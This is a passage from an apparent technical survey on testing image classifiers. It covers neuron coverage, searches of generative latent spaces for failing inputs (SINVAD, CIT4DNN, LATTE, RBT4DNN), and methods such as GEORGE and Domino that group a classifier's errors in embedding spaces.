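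In this comparison, a failure is any change in the prediction. This oracle is easy to apply and works well as long as the altered picture still shows the same thing. To check this, Duan and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each failing image and its seed. It was at least 0.8 for 71.3% of BayesWarp's failures and 32.4% of ADAPT's, and below 0.6 for 7.3% and 25.9%, respectively. BayesWarp's pictures thus seem to have stayed closer to their originals than ADAPT's, though similarity in CLIP's space doesn't guarantee that a person would give an altered picture and its original the same label. Thousands of failures from 100 images must also include many near-duplicates. BayesWarp reports altered pictures and the wrong classes they received, so an engineer still has to work out what distinction the network was relying on.

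### Why code coverage does not transfer

An unexecuted line of code is a definite gap in testing, because no test has shown anything about what it does. An uncovered neuron is different, because every neuron computes its activation for every input, whether or not the result exceeds the threshold. A low activation may even have decided the output. An uncovered neuron also doesn't necessarily mean that a test is missing, because there may be no realistic input that activates it. When Pei and colleagues tried to reach 100% coverage, they had to leave out the fully connected layers of their image networks because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

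A detector can pass a set of tests with full neuron coverage and still miss a pedestrian. In the toy detector from the previous section, neuron *a* responds to upright shapes and neuron *b* to contrast between legs and road. Suppose that the activation threshold is 0.4. The picture of the woman at (0.9, 0.5) activates both neurons, so this one test gives full coverage, and the detector passes it. If we instead divide each neuron's range into a low and a high section, say at 0.3, covering all the sections takes only one more test. A picture of an empty road at (0.1, 0.1) covers both low sections, and the detector correctly reports no pedestrian. Coverage is again 100%, but no test has combined a high *a* with a low *b*, as in the picture of the man whom the detector misses.

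A programmer can also look up what a line of code means. Pei and colleagues justified their measure by observing that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature by itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues object that neurons in a layer work together, and that some respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars. If a picture of a cat activates such a neuron during a test, the neuron counts as covered, even though nobody has tested how the network uses it for cars.

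They add that the measure would be doubtful even if every neuron stood for exactly one feature. If a driving network had one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs, a single picture with both would cover them, but it wouldn't test what the network does with a stop sign on an empty road. Testing every combination is impractical, since *n* neurons that are either on or off have 2*ⁿ* possible patterns. The smallest network in the DeepXplore experiments, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, has about 4.5 quadrillion patterns, and many of them may correspond to no digit that anyone would write.

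## Searching a generative model's latent space for test images

Many of the images that the early coverage tools produced were no longer valid inputs, because nothing in the search required them to look like photographs. Another group of methods searches the latent space of a generative model instead of changing pixels directly. The model has learned to produce the kind of image the classifier should recognise, and its outputs are passed to the classifier as tests. Because the search space comes from this separate model, it stays the same when developers retrain the network under test. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) presented a tool of this kind that later studies often use as a baseline.

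### Why a search over pixels ends in noise

SINVAD relies on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that developers train together. The encoder turns a picture *x* into a vector *z* (strictly, into a mean and a variance for each entry of *z*), and the decoder turns *z* back into a picture. Training minimises

−𝔼[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] + KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

In the first term, *p*(*x* | *z*) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original picture. The term is an average over the vectors the encoder might produce for that picture, and it is large when the decoder's picture differs from the original. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution *q* and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. It keeps the vectors clustered around the origin, so that a vector drawn from the normal distribution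 usually decodes into a plausible new picture.

Kang and colleagues compared searching over pixels with searching over latent vectors, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Both searches had the same target level of surprise adequacy, which measures an input's distance from the training data. Each search started from random values, added a random number to one entry at a time, and kept the change if it brought the score closer to the target. The two searches got about equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced an image that looks like a digit.

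A search that changes each pixel independently settles on a speckled pattern with the right score, because the score doesn't measure whether an image looks like a digit and far more images are static than digits. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10²³⁶, and hardly any of them would show a digit. In the latent space, changing one entry alters many pixels together through the decoder, so a stroke may thicken or lean. The decoder has learned to draw only digits, so nearly all the candidates look roughly like digits before the search compares them. This restriction matters more than the shorter vector, since SINVAD's vectors for digits still have 400 entries, about half the number of pixels.

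Averaging the latent vectors of two digit images and decoding the result gives a single, fairly plausible digit, whereas averaging their pixels gives an image of the two digits overlaid.

### Breeding pictures near the boundary

To find pictures close to a classifier's decision boundary, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones. It picks a picture *i*₀ from the test set, encodes it and adds random noise to the vector many times over to create a first population. It then decodes each vector into a picture *i*, runs the tested classifier *N* on it and computes a score, where lower is better:

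*f*(*i*) = ∞ if *N*(*i*) = *N*(*i*₀), and otherwise |Enc(*i*) − Enc(*i*₀)|

Enc is the encoder. If the original is a 4, a candidate that the classifier still labels 4 gets an infinite score, however close it is to the original. Of two candidates labelled 9, at distances of 1.5 and 2.0 from the original, the one at 1.5 ranks higher. The algorithm cuts two surviving vectors at the same place, joins the front of one to the back of the other, adds a little noise and repeats the procedure with the offspring. The search needs only the classifier's prediction, so a tester can use it on a closed model.

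Kang and colleagues generated 10,000 such pictures and checked whether they lay near the boundary. They ran the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off, measured the standard deviation of each class's predicted probability across runs, and added these up over all classes. The total was 0.75 for the generated digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. For colour images, the totals were 0.79 and 0.02, respectively.

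A picture near the boundary isn't necessarily a failure. One of the published examples could be a 4 or a 9, so neither answer is clearly wrong. A later version of the work, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, concludes that the latent space matches people's idea of a realistic input well, but a realistic picture can still be ambiguous. Kang and colleagues also searched for street-number images on which two networks disagreed. They suggest that if many of these had grey backgrounds, a tester might infer that one network has trouble with them, but they call the results far from conclusive.

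In a more convincing experiment, the researchers planted a fault by swapping some of the 0 and 1 labels in the training data for digit classifiers, increasing the share from one classifier to the next. For each classifier, they ran many searches that started with a picture of one digit and tried to change it into a picture the classifier would label as the other, and recorded how often the searches succeeded. The success rate rose when only a small share of the labels was swapped, whereas the error rate on the standard test set barely moved until the share was large.

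Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, also tried to recover the cause of a planted fault. They used a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes a class label as an additional input, to generate images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They treated the label as the correct answer, assuming that the decoder draws the sign the label specifies. Their search follows the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to the 16-entry latent vector. It produced a wrong answer in 76% of tests, compared with 8% for random vectors. For a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 2%. "No entry" signs had the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 2.6%, probably because their colour and shape are so distinctive.

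They then trained a faulty classifier by mislabelling the training images that had the brightest borders, about 10% of the total. For one sign, "no passing", they grouped the failing tests by their latent vectors. The largest group had 385 members, and the picture at its centre had a bright border. This centre differed from the average vector of bright-bordered images by at most 0.41 in any dimension. For the original classifier, every group's centre differed from that average by more than 1.09 in at least one dimension. The search used no information about brightness, but its results still pointed to a distinction that a test plan might have omitted.

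### Counting cells in a latent space

These searches return failures, but they don't show which parts of the latent space remain unexplored. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, proposes a coverage measure for this purpose. ("Manifold" here refers to the small part of the space of all possible images in which realistic images lie.) The tester encodes pictures into *d* dimensions and cuts each dimension into *k* sections that hold equal shares of the training data, which gives *k*ᵈ cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test:

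coverage = (number of cells reached) / *k*ᵈ

Byun's example divides each of two latent dimensions into ten sections, which makes 100 cells. The 45 selected handwritten digits fall in 34 of those cells, so coverage is 34%. A tester can decode a point in an uncovered cell and look at the resulting image, whereas an uncovered neuron gives the tester little idea of what to do next. In the example, one uncovered cell decodes into a 0 with a shape that none of the selected digits has.

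To test whether this coverage helps find failures, Byun built test sets by keeping only pictures that raised coverage of a seven-dimensional latent space. This helped in only one of three tasks, steering, where 31–65% of the selected pictures caused an excessive error in the three networks tested, compared with 16–17% of randomly selected ones. For three classifiers of small photographs, there was hardly any difference. For three digit classifiers, the selected pictures caused fewer failures than random ones (7–8% compared with about 11%), while pictures selected by surprise adequacy, which uses the tested network's own activations, caused failures 15–27% of the time.

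Full coverage is also out of reach for all but the smallest latent spaces. With 20 dimensions in ten bins each, there are 10²⁰ cells, and a computer that ran a million tests per second would need about three million years to visit them all. Combinatorial testing, which software engineers developed for programs with many settings, requires the tests to cover only every combination of bins for each pair of dimensions. Twenty dimensions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of bins, so there are 19,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of dimensions. In theory, as few as 100 tests might be enough, though the actual number is usually higher.

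A table of tests that covers all the pairs is called a covering array. Here is one for three dimensions with two bins each:

| Test | Stroke thickness | Slant | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of low and high, so these four tests cover every pair of values that all eight would. But no test has a high value in all three columns, so if the classifier fails only on digits that are thick, slanted and large, all four tests pass.

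With 20 dimensions this gap is much larger. There are 1,140 ways to choose three dimensions and 1,000 combinations of bins for each, or 1.14 million triples. A set of 200 tests can cover at most a fifth of them. As *TestifAI* (2026) notes, a pairwise array leaves the remaining dimensions unconstrained, so a pair that causes trouble only when other dimensions take certain values may appear just once, without those values. Each test also samples only one point in its cell, leaving the rest untested.

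*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites the usual defence of pairwise testing, that most software failures involve only a few parameters. This may not apply to a latent space. A programmer names a program's parameters and uses them separately. A VAE's axes are learned in training, and the normal distribution used as the training target is the same in every direction, so an axis need not correspond to a single property such as slant. A failure that depends on two visible properties may then depend on six or seven axes.

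*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a test generator. It builds on input distribution coverage, a measure that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) introduced in *Input Distribution Coverage*. The generator divides each latent dimension into bins of equal probability and builds a covering array. For each row of the array, it picks a point in the cell that the row describes and decodes it into an image. The array depends only on the number of dimensions and bins, so testers can compute it once and reuse it for other datasets, or shuffle its columns to get new tests. Dola and colleagues prefer to cover triples because these give more varied images, even though the arrays take longer to compute.

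CIT4DNN can also restrict the tests to rare inputs. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors lie in a fairly narrow band of distances from the origin, around √20 ≈ 4.5 for 20 dimensions. The tool can limit the covering array to combinations of bins that reach a chosen region outside this band, where vectors are rare. In one example with digits, the region lies outside the band that holds 99.99% of the probability but inside the band that holds 99.9999%, so only about one random vector in 10,000 would land in it.

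According to Dola and colleagues, CIT4DNN achieved nine times the coverage of SINVAD, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it found 111 times as many faults. The fault counts are more informative than the coverage figure, which means little because CIT4DNN reaches 100% on this measure by construction and SINVAD was not designed for it. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that the tool looks for rare inputs instead of weaknesses, and that a rare input may not expose any. This describes the method fairly, but testers who want to know what their tests have missed may accept some wasted tests.

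For very small networks, engineers can try to check every point in a cell instead of just one. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) examined a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking in images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained a decoder to generate such images from two inputs, the true distance and the car's angle to the marking, and divided the plane of these two values into 400 cells. For each cell, a solver either proves that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance, returns a counterexample or stops without an answer. A proof applies only to the images that the decoder can generate from that cell. Such solvers also scale poorly to larger networks.

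### How many of the pictures are valid

A decoder makes noise unlikely, but it does not guarantee that people would still give the picture its stated label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists this as a frequent problem for methods that manipulate a latent space. The problem grows with distance from the origin. When Speth and colleagues drew vectors without any search, the traffic-sign classifier made no errors at the origin. It made errors on 8% of pictures when each entry could be up to one standard deviation from zero, and on 33% when the limit was two. Some of these are presumably real failures on unusual signs, but the researchers note that vectors far from the origin can decode into unrealistic pictures. A tool that looks for rare inputs works in the region where real failures and unrealistic pictures are both more common.

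Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how often people accept such pictures. They used Mimicry, an existing tool built on StyleGAN2, which is a generative adversarial network (a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones). Mimicry starts from a picture of one class and mixes in features of a rival class until the classifier's prediction flips. Before each search, the researchers pulled the latent vector *w* towards the average vector *w̄*, a technique called truncation:

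*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, an entry that was 2.0 above its average ends up 1.2 above it. The researchers discarded pictures that failed an automatic check of similarity and confidence. Two assessors then judged whether each remaining picture was a valid example of its class. The assessors judged 25 pictures for each setting, all of which had changed the classifier's prediction.

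| Dataset | Truncation | Accepted as valid | Starting vectors used | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | none | 44% | 504 | 0.194 |
| MNIST (digits) | ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 455 | 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | none | 92% | 431 | 0.240 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | ψ = 0.6 | 96% | 392 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | none | 52% | 275 | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ψ = 0.6 | 68% | 158 | 0.383 |

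Without truncation, more than half of the digits that passed the automatic check and would have been counted as failures were not valid tests. Truncation helped on all three datasets, but it made the accepted pictures less varied, as measured by the average perceptual distance between them. An adaptive version, which lowers ψ separately for each starting vector, yielded 15 valid digits from only 161 starting vectors but did not help on CIFAR-10. With 25 pictures per setting, a single picture shifts the rate by four percentage points, so the exact best setting is uncertain. Truncation also moves every vector towards the average, and so away from the rare inputs that CIT4DNN tries to reach, an effect these figures don't measure.

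Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, control the distance from the starting picture instead. Their tool, LATTE, encodes a picture together with an "anchor", a picture from a different class, and by default moves three tenths of the way from one to the other:

*z*′ = *z*ₛₑₑ𝒹 + 0.3 (*z*ₐₙ𝒸ₕₒᵣ − *z*ₛₑₑ𝒹)

It then replaces each part of the result with the nearest entry in the autoencoder's learned codebook of 512 vectors, which keeps the result close to what the decoder can draw well. Each anchor gives one test without repeated optimisation, and a tester can try many anchors around the same picture.

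| Network | Measure | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (digits) | failures | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | failures | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE's pictures also stayed closer to their originals, with an average cosine distance of 0.11 for digits and 0.07 for ImageNet, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for SINVAD and 0.16 and 0.11 for Mimicry. The paper is unclear whether its budget of 10,000 tests applies to each of the 100 starting pictures or to all 100 together, so these failure counts are useful only for comparing the tools.

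More importantly, this comparison counts any change of prediction as a failure and measures distances with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, rather than by human judgment. LATTE is designed to move an image of a 4, for example, partway towards another digit, so a person might sometimes agree with the changed prediction. The same doubt applies to a second experiment, in which two street-number classifiers, each about 96% accurate, disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 pictures from LATTE and on 2,463 from CIT4DNN. The disagreements may come from weak spots in one of the classifiers or from ambiguous pictures, and counting them doesn't show which. Duan, Dwyer and Yang themselves treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. Until people judge a sample of LATTE's pictures, it is unclear how many of its additional failures would still count as failures under the check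 that Merabishvili and colleagues applied.

### What the generator cannot draw

Even if every picture were valid, the search could vary only what the generator has learned to represent. The toy pedestrian detector, for example, misses a man because his trousers match the asphalt. A VAE trained on street scenes might use its 20 dimensions for the pedestrian's size and position, the brightness of the scene and the direction of the light. Training rewards it for reproducing pixels, and the contrast between a distant pair of legs and the road affects very few of them. If none of the 20 dimensions captures this contrast, no vector decodes into the picture that the detector gets wrong. A tester could then reach 100% coverage of the cells and still miss the failure.

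Speth and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose bright borders for their planted fault partly because the VAE had already learned to represent brightness. The search would have missed a fault that the latent space cannot represent or that is absent from the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, all their reconstructions were blurred, and they could not test a classifier.

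Generators have improved since the first of these tools, and LATTE works on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Better generators lose less detail, but they still learn from a particular set of pictures. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) illustrate both the value of the approach and its dependence on the data. They computed how strongly each dimension of a StyleGAN2 generator affects a digit classifier's score for the correct class, averaged over many pictures, and ranked the dimensions by this effect. Starting from an average digit, they then shifted one highly ranked dimension at a time until the score fell to 0.5.

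The ranking uses the tested classifier's gradient, so it selects the generator dimensions that matter to that classifier. The pictures also show what each dimension does. Among the top ten, three mostly added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid parts of it and one made it fainter. An engineer can use such a list more easily than a set of misclassified digits. But the generator could vary the noise because Le Coz and colleagues had deliberately added blur and noise to half of the training images. The deformed shapes are better evidence of discovery, because the researchers had not deliberately deformed any training images.

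### Pictures from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a generative model, but starts from a written requirement. One such requirement forbids a driving network to accelerate when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead in the same lane. The generative model produces pictures that match the condition, a vehicle close ahead, and the test fails if the network's acceleration output is above zero. Because the requirement already specifies the correct behaviour, nobody has to label each picture.

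The requirement comes from a section of the Virginia driving code that forbids following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues made it weaker than the law. It applies only within ten metres, which is closer than the law would ever allow, and it doesn't require the network to brake. A network that breaks the requirement therefore breaks the law, but one that satisfies it may still follow too closely.

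The method has three steps:

1. It labels the training pictures with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane". For the driving data, a program derives these terms from a scene graph, a description of the objects in a picture and the relations between them.
2. It selects the pictures that satisfy the condition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text.
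3. It generates new pictures from the condition, runs the network on them and checks the output against the demand.

The second step was necessary because Flux without fine-tuning generated cars driving in the opposite direction and changed the camera height. Mozumder and colleagues applied the method to 23 requirements on four datasets of digits, faces, everyday photographs and driving scenes. They report that the images were realistic and varied, mostly matched their conditions, and revealed faults.

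An unguided latent search would have needed luck to find a network accelerating towards a car eight metres ahead, because it cannot target that scene. Comparing the network's outputs for the original and generated pictures would show only that the output had changed, or no change if the network accelerated in both. The requirement makes the output wrong by definition and links the failure to a rule that a safety engineer can cite.

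Conversely, suppose the network accelerates only when the car ahead has a bright background, which no requirement mentions. RBT4DNN's pictures also vary in background, so the network may fail on a few of them, but RBT4DNN would report those failures under the ten-metre requirement without showing what the pictures have in common. A search that groups its failures in the latent space can isolate the bright backgrounds, as Speth and colleagues did with traffic signs, provided that the generator represents brightness. Someone must then decide whether the group matters for safety. RBT4DNN also depends on its generator. If Flux never draws a certain kind of trailer, RBT4DNN cannot test whether the network stops accelerating behind one, however carefully engineers write the requirement.

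## Grouping a classifier's errors in an embedding space

Slice discovery uses real, labelled examples, so it largely avoids two problems with generated test pictures, which are that the picture may not be valid and the classifier's answer may not be wrong. A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share some property, such as photographs taken at night. An engineer runs the classifier on a labelled test set, marks the errors and embeds every example as a vector. An algorithm then looks for groups of nearby vectors where errors concentrate, and a person or a second model describes each group in words. Ideally, the description names a property that nobody had thought to list.

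### Hidden strata in medical images

Much of the early motivation came from radiology. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

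The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC for pneumothorax as a whole was 0.87. A radiologist who looked through the missed cases noticed that many of them showed no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

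Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains distinct subtypes that the labels do not separate. They found a milder case in a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A radiologist had labelled those fractures by location and appearance in advance. A list of subtypes, like the list of attributes in an operational design domain (ODD), protects only against weaknesses in the subtypes its author thinks of. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the metadata that developers have.

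They also tried to find the subtypes automatically. They took the network's last internal representation of each pneumothorax case and applied k-means, an algorithm that divides points into *k* clusters around *k* centres. They compared a cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the known subtypes were almost equally common in both clusters.

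### GEORGE: clustering the tested model's own representations

GEORGE, an algorithm from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), develops this idea and adds a repair step. It takes the activations in the last layer before the output and compresses them into a few dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Then it clusters each class separately. To choose the number of clusters, it uses the silhouette score, which for a single point is

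*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A point with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 0.75, so it fits its cluster well. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, which often have the most errors, so GEORGE splits the clusters further and keeps the pieces that score well. Finally, it trains a new network to minimise the average loss on the cluster where that loss is currently highest, instead of the average loss over all the data.

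Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the tested model's own representations because the model's output depends only on the activations in its last layer. If two subtypes had the same distribution there, the model would perform equally well on both. So if it performs worse on one, the two must be at least partly separate in that space, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the more separate they are.

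GEORGE was tested on datasets where classifiers have known weak spots. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show a bird in front of the matching background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each weak subtype. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subtype, and recall is the share of the subtype that ended up in the cluster.

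| Weak subtype | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The clusters gathered most of the rare subtypes, but about four out of five pictures in the cluster for waterbirds on land showed something else. Retraining with the clusters still raised accuracy on the worst subtype of Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%, though overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. A cluster this mixed would be much less helpful to a person trying to work out what its pictures have in common.

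The skin lesion images provide the best evidence that GEORGE can find unlabelled groups. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also divided the benign images without a patch. At least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters showed lesions that had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The researchers had not given the network any labels for patches or biopsies. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for images without a patch and 0.875 for the biopsied lesions, so the clusters revealed that it was weaker on cases that doctors also found difficult.

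### Domino: fitting groups to embeddings and errors together

GEORGE forms clusters without looking at which examples the model got wrong. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, let the errors help shape the groups. Their method embeds the examples with an auxiliary model, such as CLIP for photographs, and assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices. Every slice *Sⱼ* has a bell-shaped distribution over the embedding space, a distribution over true labels and a distribution over the classifier's predictions. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise

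Σ*ᵢ* log Σ*ⱼ* *P*(*Sⱼ*) · *P*(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) · *P*(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ · *P*(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of example *i*, *yᵢ* its true label and *ŷᵢ* the prediction. The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0 the method ignores errors and groups examples only by appearance.

In an invented test set for the toy pedestrian detector, every picture shows a pedestrian, so the label doesn't affect the calculation. Domino has to assign the picture of the man whose trousers match the asphalt to one of two slices. The detector missed him.

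| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pictures | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Density at the man's embedding | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product of these two | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Share of the slice that the detector misses | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Product of all three | 0.009 | 0.048 |

Based on appearance alone, the man has a 0.18 / 0.24 = 75% probability of belonging to slice A. With γ = 1, the calculation also includes the miss, and his probability of belonging to slice B is 0.048 / 0.057, or about 84%. Domino then recalculates each slice from its new members and repeats the procedure until the slices stop changing.

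To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for their class. It then compares the difference with the CLIP embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. Without the subtraction, the closest match for slice B would be something like "pedestrian". The method needs only the tested model's predictions, so it also works on closed models.

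To measure how often such methods succeed, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a known slice with poor performance, because they had made a subtype rare in the training data, linked it to a misleading cue or given it wrong labels. They also simulated some of the classifiers to control where the errors fell. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

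Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. The planted slices come from categories and metadata already in the datasets, so each corresponds to a named concept. Failures that follow a distinction nobody has named might be harder for CLIP to represent and for Domino to describe. On the slices with a misleading cue, a crude baseline that only grouped examples by true label and prediction did better than the mixture model.

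### A failure as a direction

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of clusters. For each class, they embed held-out images with CLIP and train a second, very simple classifier to predict whether the tested model got each image right. This is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two sets of points. It chooses a vector *w* and a number *b* to minimise

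½ ‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ*ᵢ* max(0, 1 − *cᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *b*))

where *xᵢ* is an image's embedding and *cᵢ* is 1 if the model was right and −1 if it was wrong. The sum penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the first term favours a wide gap between the two sets, and *C* sets the balance. The result is a score for any image:

*h*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The SVM gives the most negative scores to the images it predicts will be hardest for the model. Because the SVM's boundary is flat, it can detect only a simple pattern that many errors share.

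Suppose that CLIP had only two dimensions and that training gave *w* = (3, 1) and *b* = −2. A pedestrian in light jeans at (0.8, 0.6) scores 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.0, so the SVM expects the detector to find her. A man in asphalt-grey trousers at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.84 + 0.96 − 2 = −0.2, so it expects a miss. To put the pattern into words, the method takes a neutral caption with embedding *r* and a more specific one with embedding *c*, and computes the direction from one to the other:

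*d* = (*c* − *r*) / ‖*c* − *r*‖

If "a photo of a pedestrian" lies at (0.6, 0.8) and adding "in grey trousers" moves the caption to the man's point, *d* is about (−0.89, 0.45) and *w* · *d* is −2.2. If adding "in light jeans" moves it to the woman's point instead, *w* · *d* is 1.4. The method therefore picks grey trousers to describe the failure.

The main test used a network that classifies faces in CelebA as old or young. Jain and colleagues selected the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images, but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged as likely errors. In another test, the researchers removed three quarters of the training images of one subtype in each of 20 classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for the depleted subtype ranked first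 in 80% of the classes and among the top two in 95%.

The method also found a pattern that nobody had planted. In chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the images it flagged were blurrier and darker than the rest. Many had been taken from front to back, which radiographers do mostly when a patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the class, 55% of the network's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The network may therefore have been using the patient's position as a clue to illness.

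Jain and colleagues' SVM finds only one direction per class, which is a serious restriction. They acknowledge that a class may have several important failures and that their method finds only the most prominent. Domino can separate several, but its descriptions of the failures on CelebA included "a photo of tina turner", because it picks the phrase closest to the average of the slice. The SVM's captions pointed more clearly to gender, though its candidate captions came from a short list of facial attributes that already included "man" and "woman".

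### Which latent space to search

Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies that the tested model's own latent space should be the best place to look for its failures. Jain and colleagues tried this on the CelebA task by training their SVMs on the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The results were worse than with CLIP or Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet whose results were close to CLIP's. The new SVMs ranked images in nearly the same order as the network's confidence did, so they added little information beyond the network's output.

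They attribute this to the network fitting its training data so closely that it made almost no errors on it. The network may have memorised the few old women it saw in training, in which case their representations would differ from those of old women in the test set. The SVMs based on the network's own activations predicted that it would be right on every training image, including those of the minority groups, so they were useless for choosing which images to emphasise in retraining. Doubling the weight of the training images flagged by the CLIP-based SVMs raised accuracy on young men from 56.8% to 59.0% and on old women from 54.2% to 56.8%. Doubling the weight of all the minority images, which requires knowing which images those are, raised accuracy to 60.0% and 56.9%.

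This result is consistent with the argument for using the model's own space, but that argument guarantees little. Two subtypes with different accuracy must be separate in the last layer, but perhaps only along the direction that determines the output, which is what confidence measures. In the toy detector, the man in grey trousers lies at (0.9, 0.1) and has a score of −0.1. Someone crouching in white trousers might lie at (0.45, 1.0), which also gives 2 × 0.45 + 1.0 − 2 = −0.1. The detector misses both by the same margin but for different reasons. The reasons are visible in the plane of *a* and *b*, but a network that had compressed the two activations into their weighted sum would give both people the same representation. An engineer could tell from it that both pictures are hard, but couldn't tell that the reasons differ.

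Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings more broadly while keeping the rest of Domino fixed. On photographs, they took the ten most typical members of the discovered slice and measured what share belonged to the planted one. For classifiers they had actually trained, the classifier's own activations did nearly 15 percentage points worse than CLIP. They also did worse than BiT, an image model with no text component, so the advantage of an auxiliary model does not depend on language. The difference was much smaller where the classifier relied on a misleading cue, presumably because it must represent a cue to use it. If a subtype is merely rare in the training data, the classifier may never have learned what sets it apart, and its activations may then contain little that an algorithm could use to find it.

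The evidence from GEORGE is mixed. Using BiT embeddings instead of the network's own raised the precision of the cluster for blond men from 0.14 to 0.93, and accuracy on the worst subtype after retraining from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other three datasets, the network's own representations worked better. Jain and colleagues also tested only one task, with a correlation they had deliberately strengthened. Still, these results show that the tested model's own dimensions are not always the right ones to search. An engineer with access to the internals would do well to try both.

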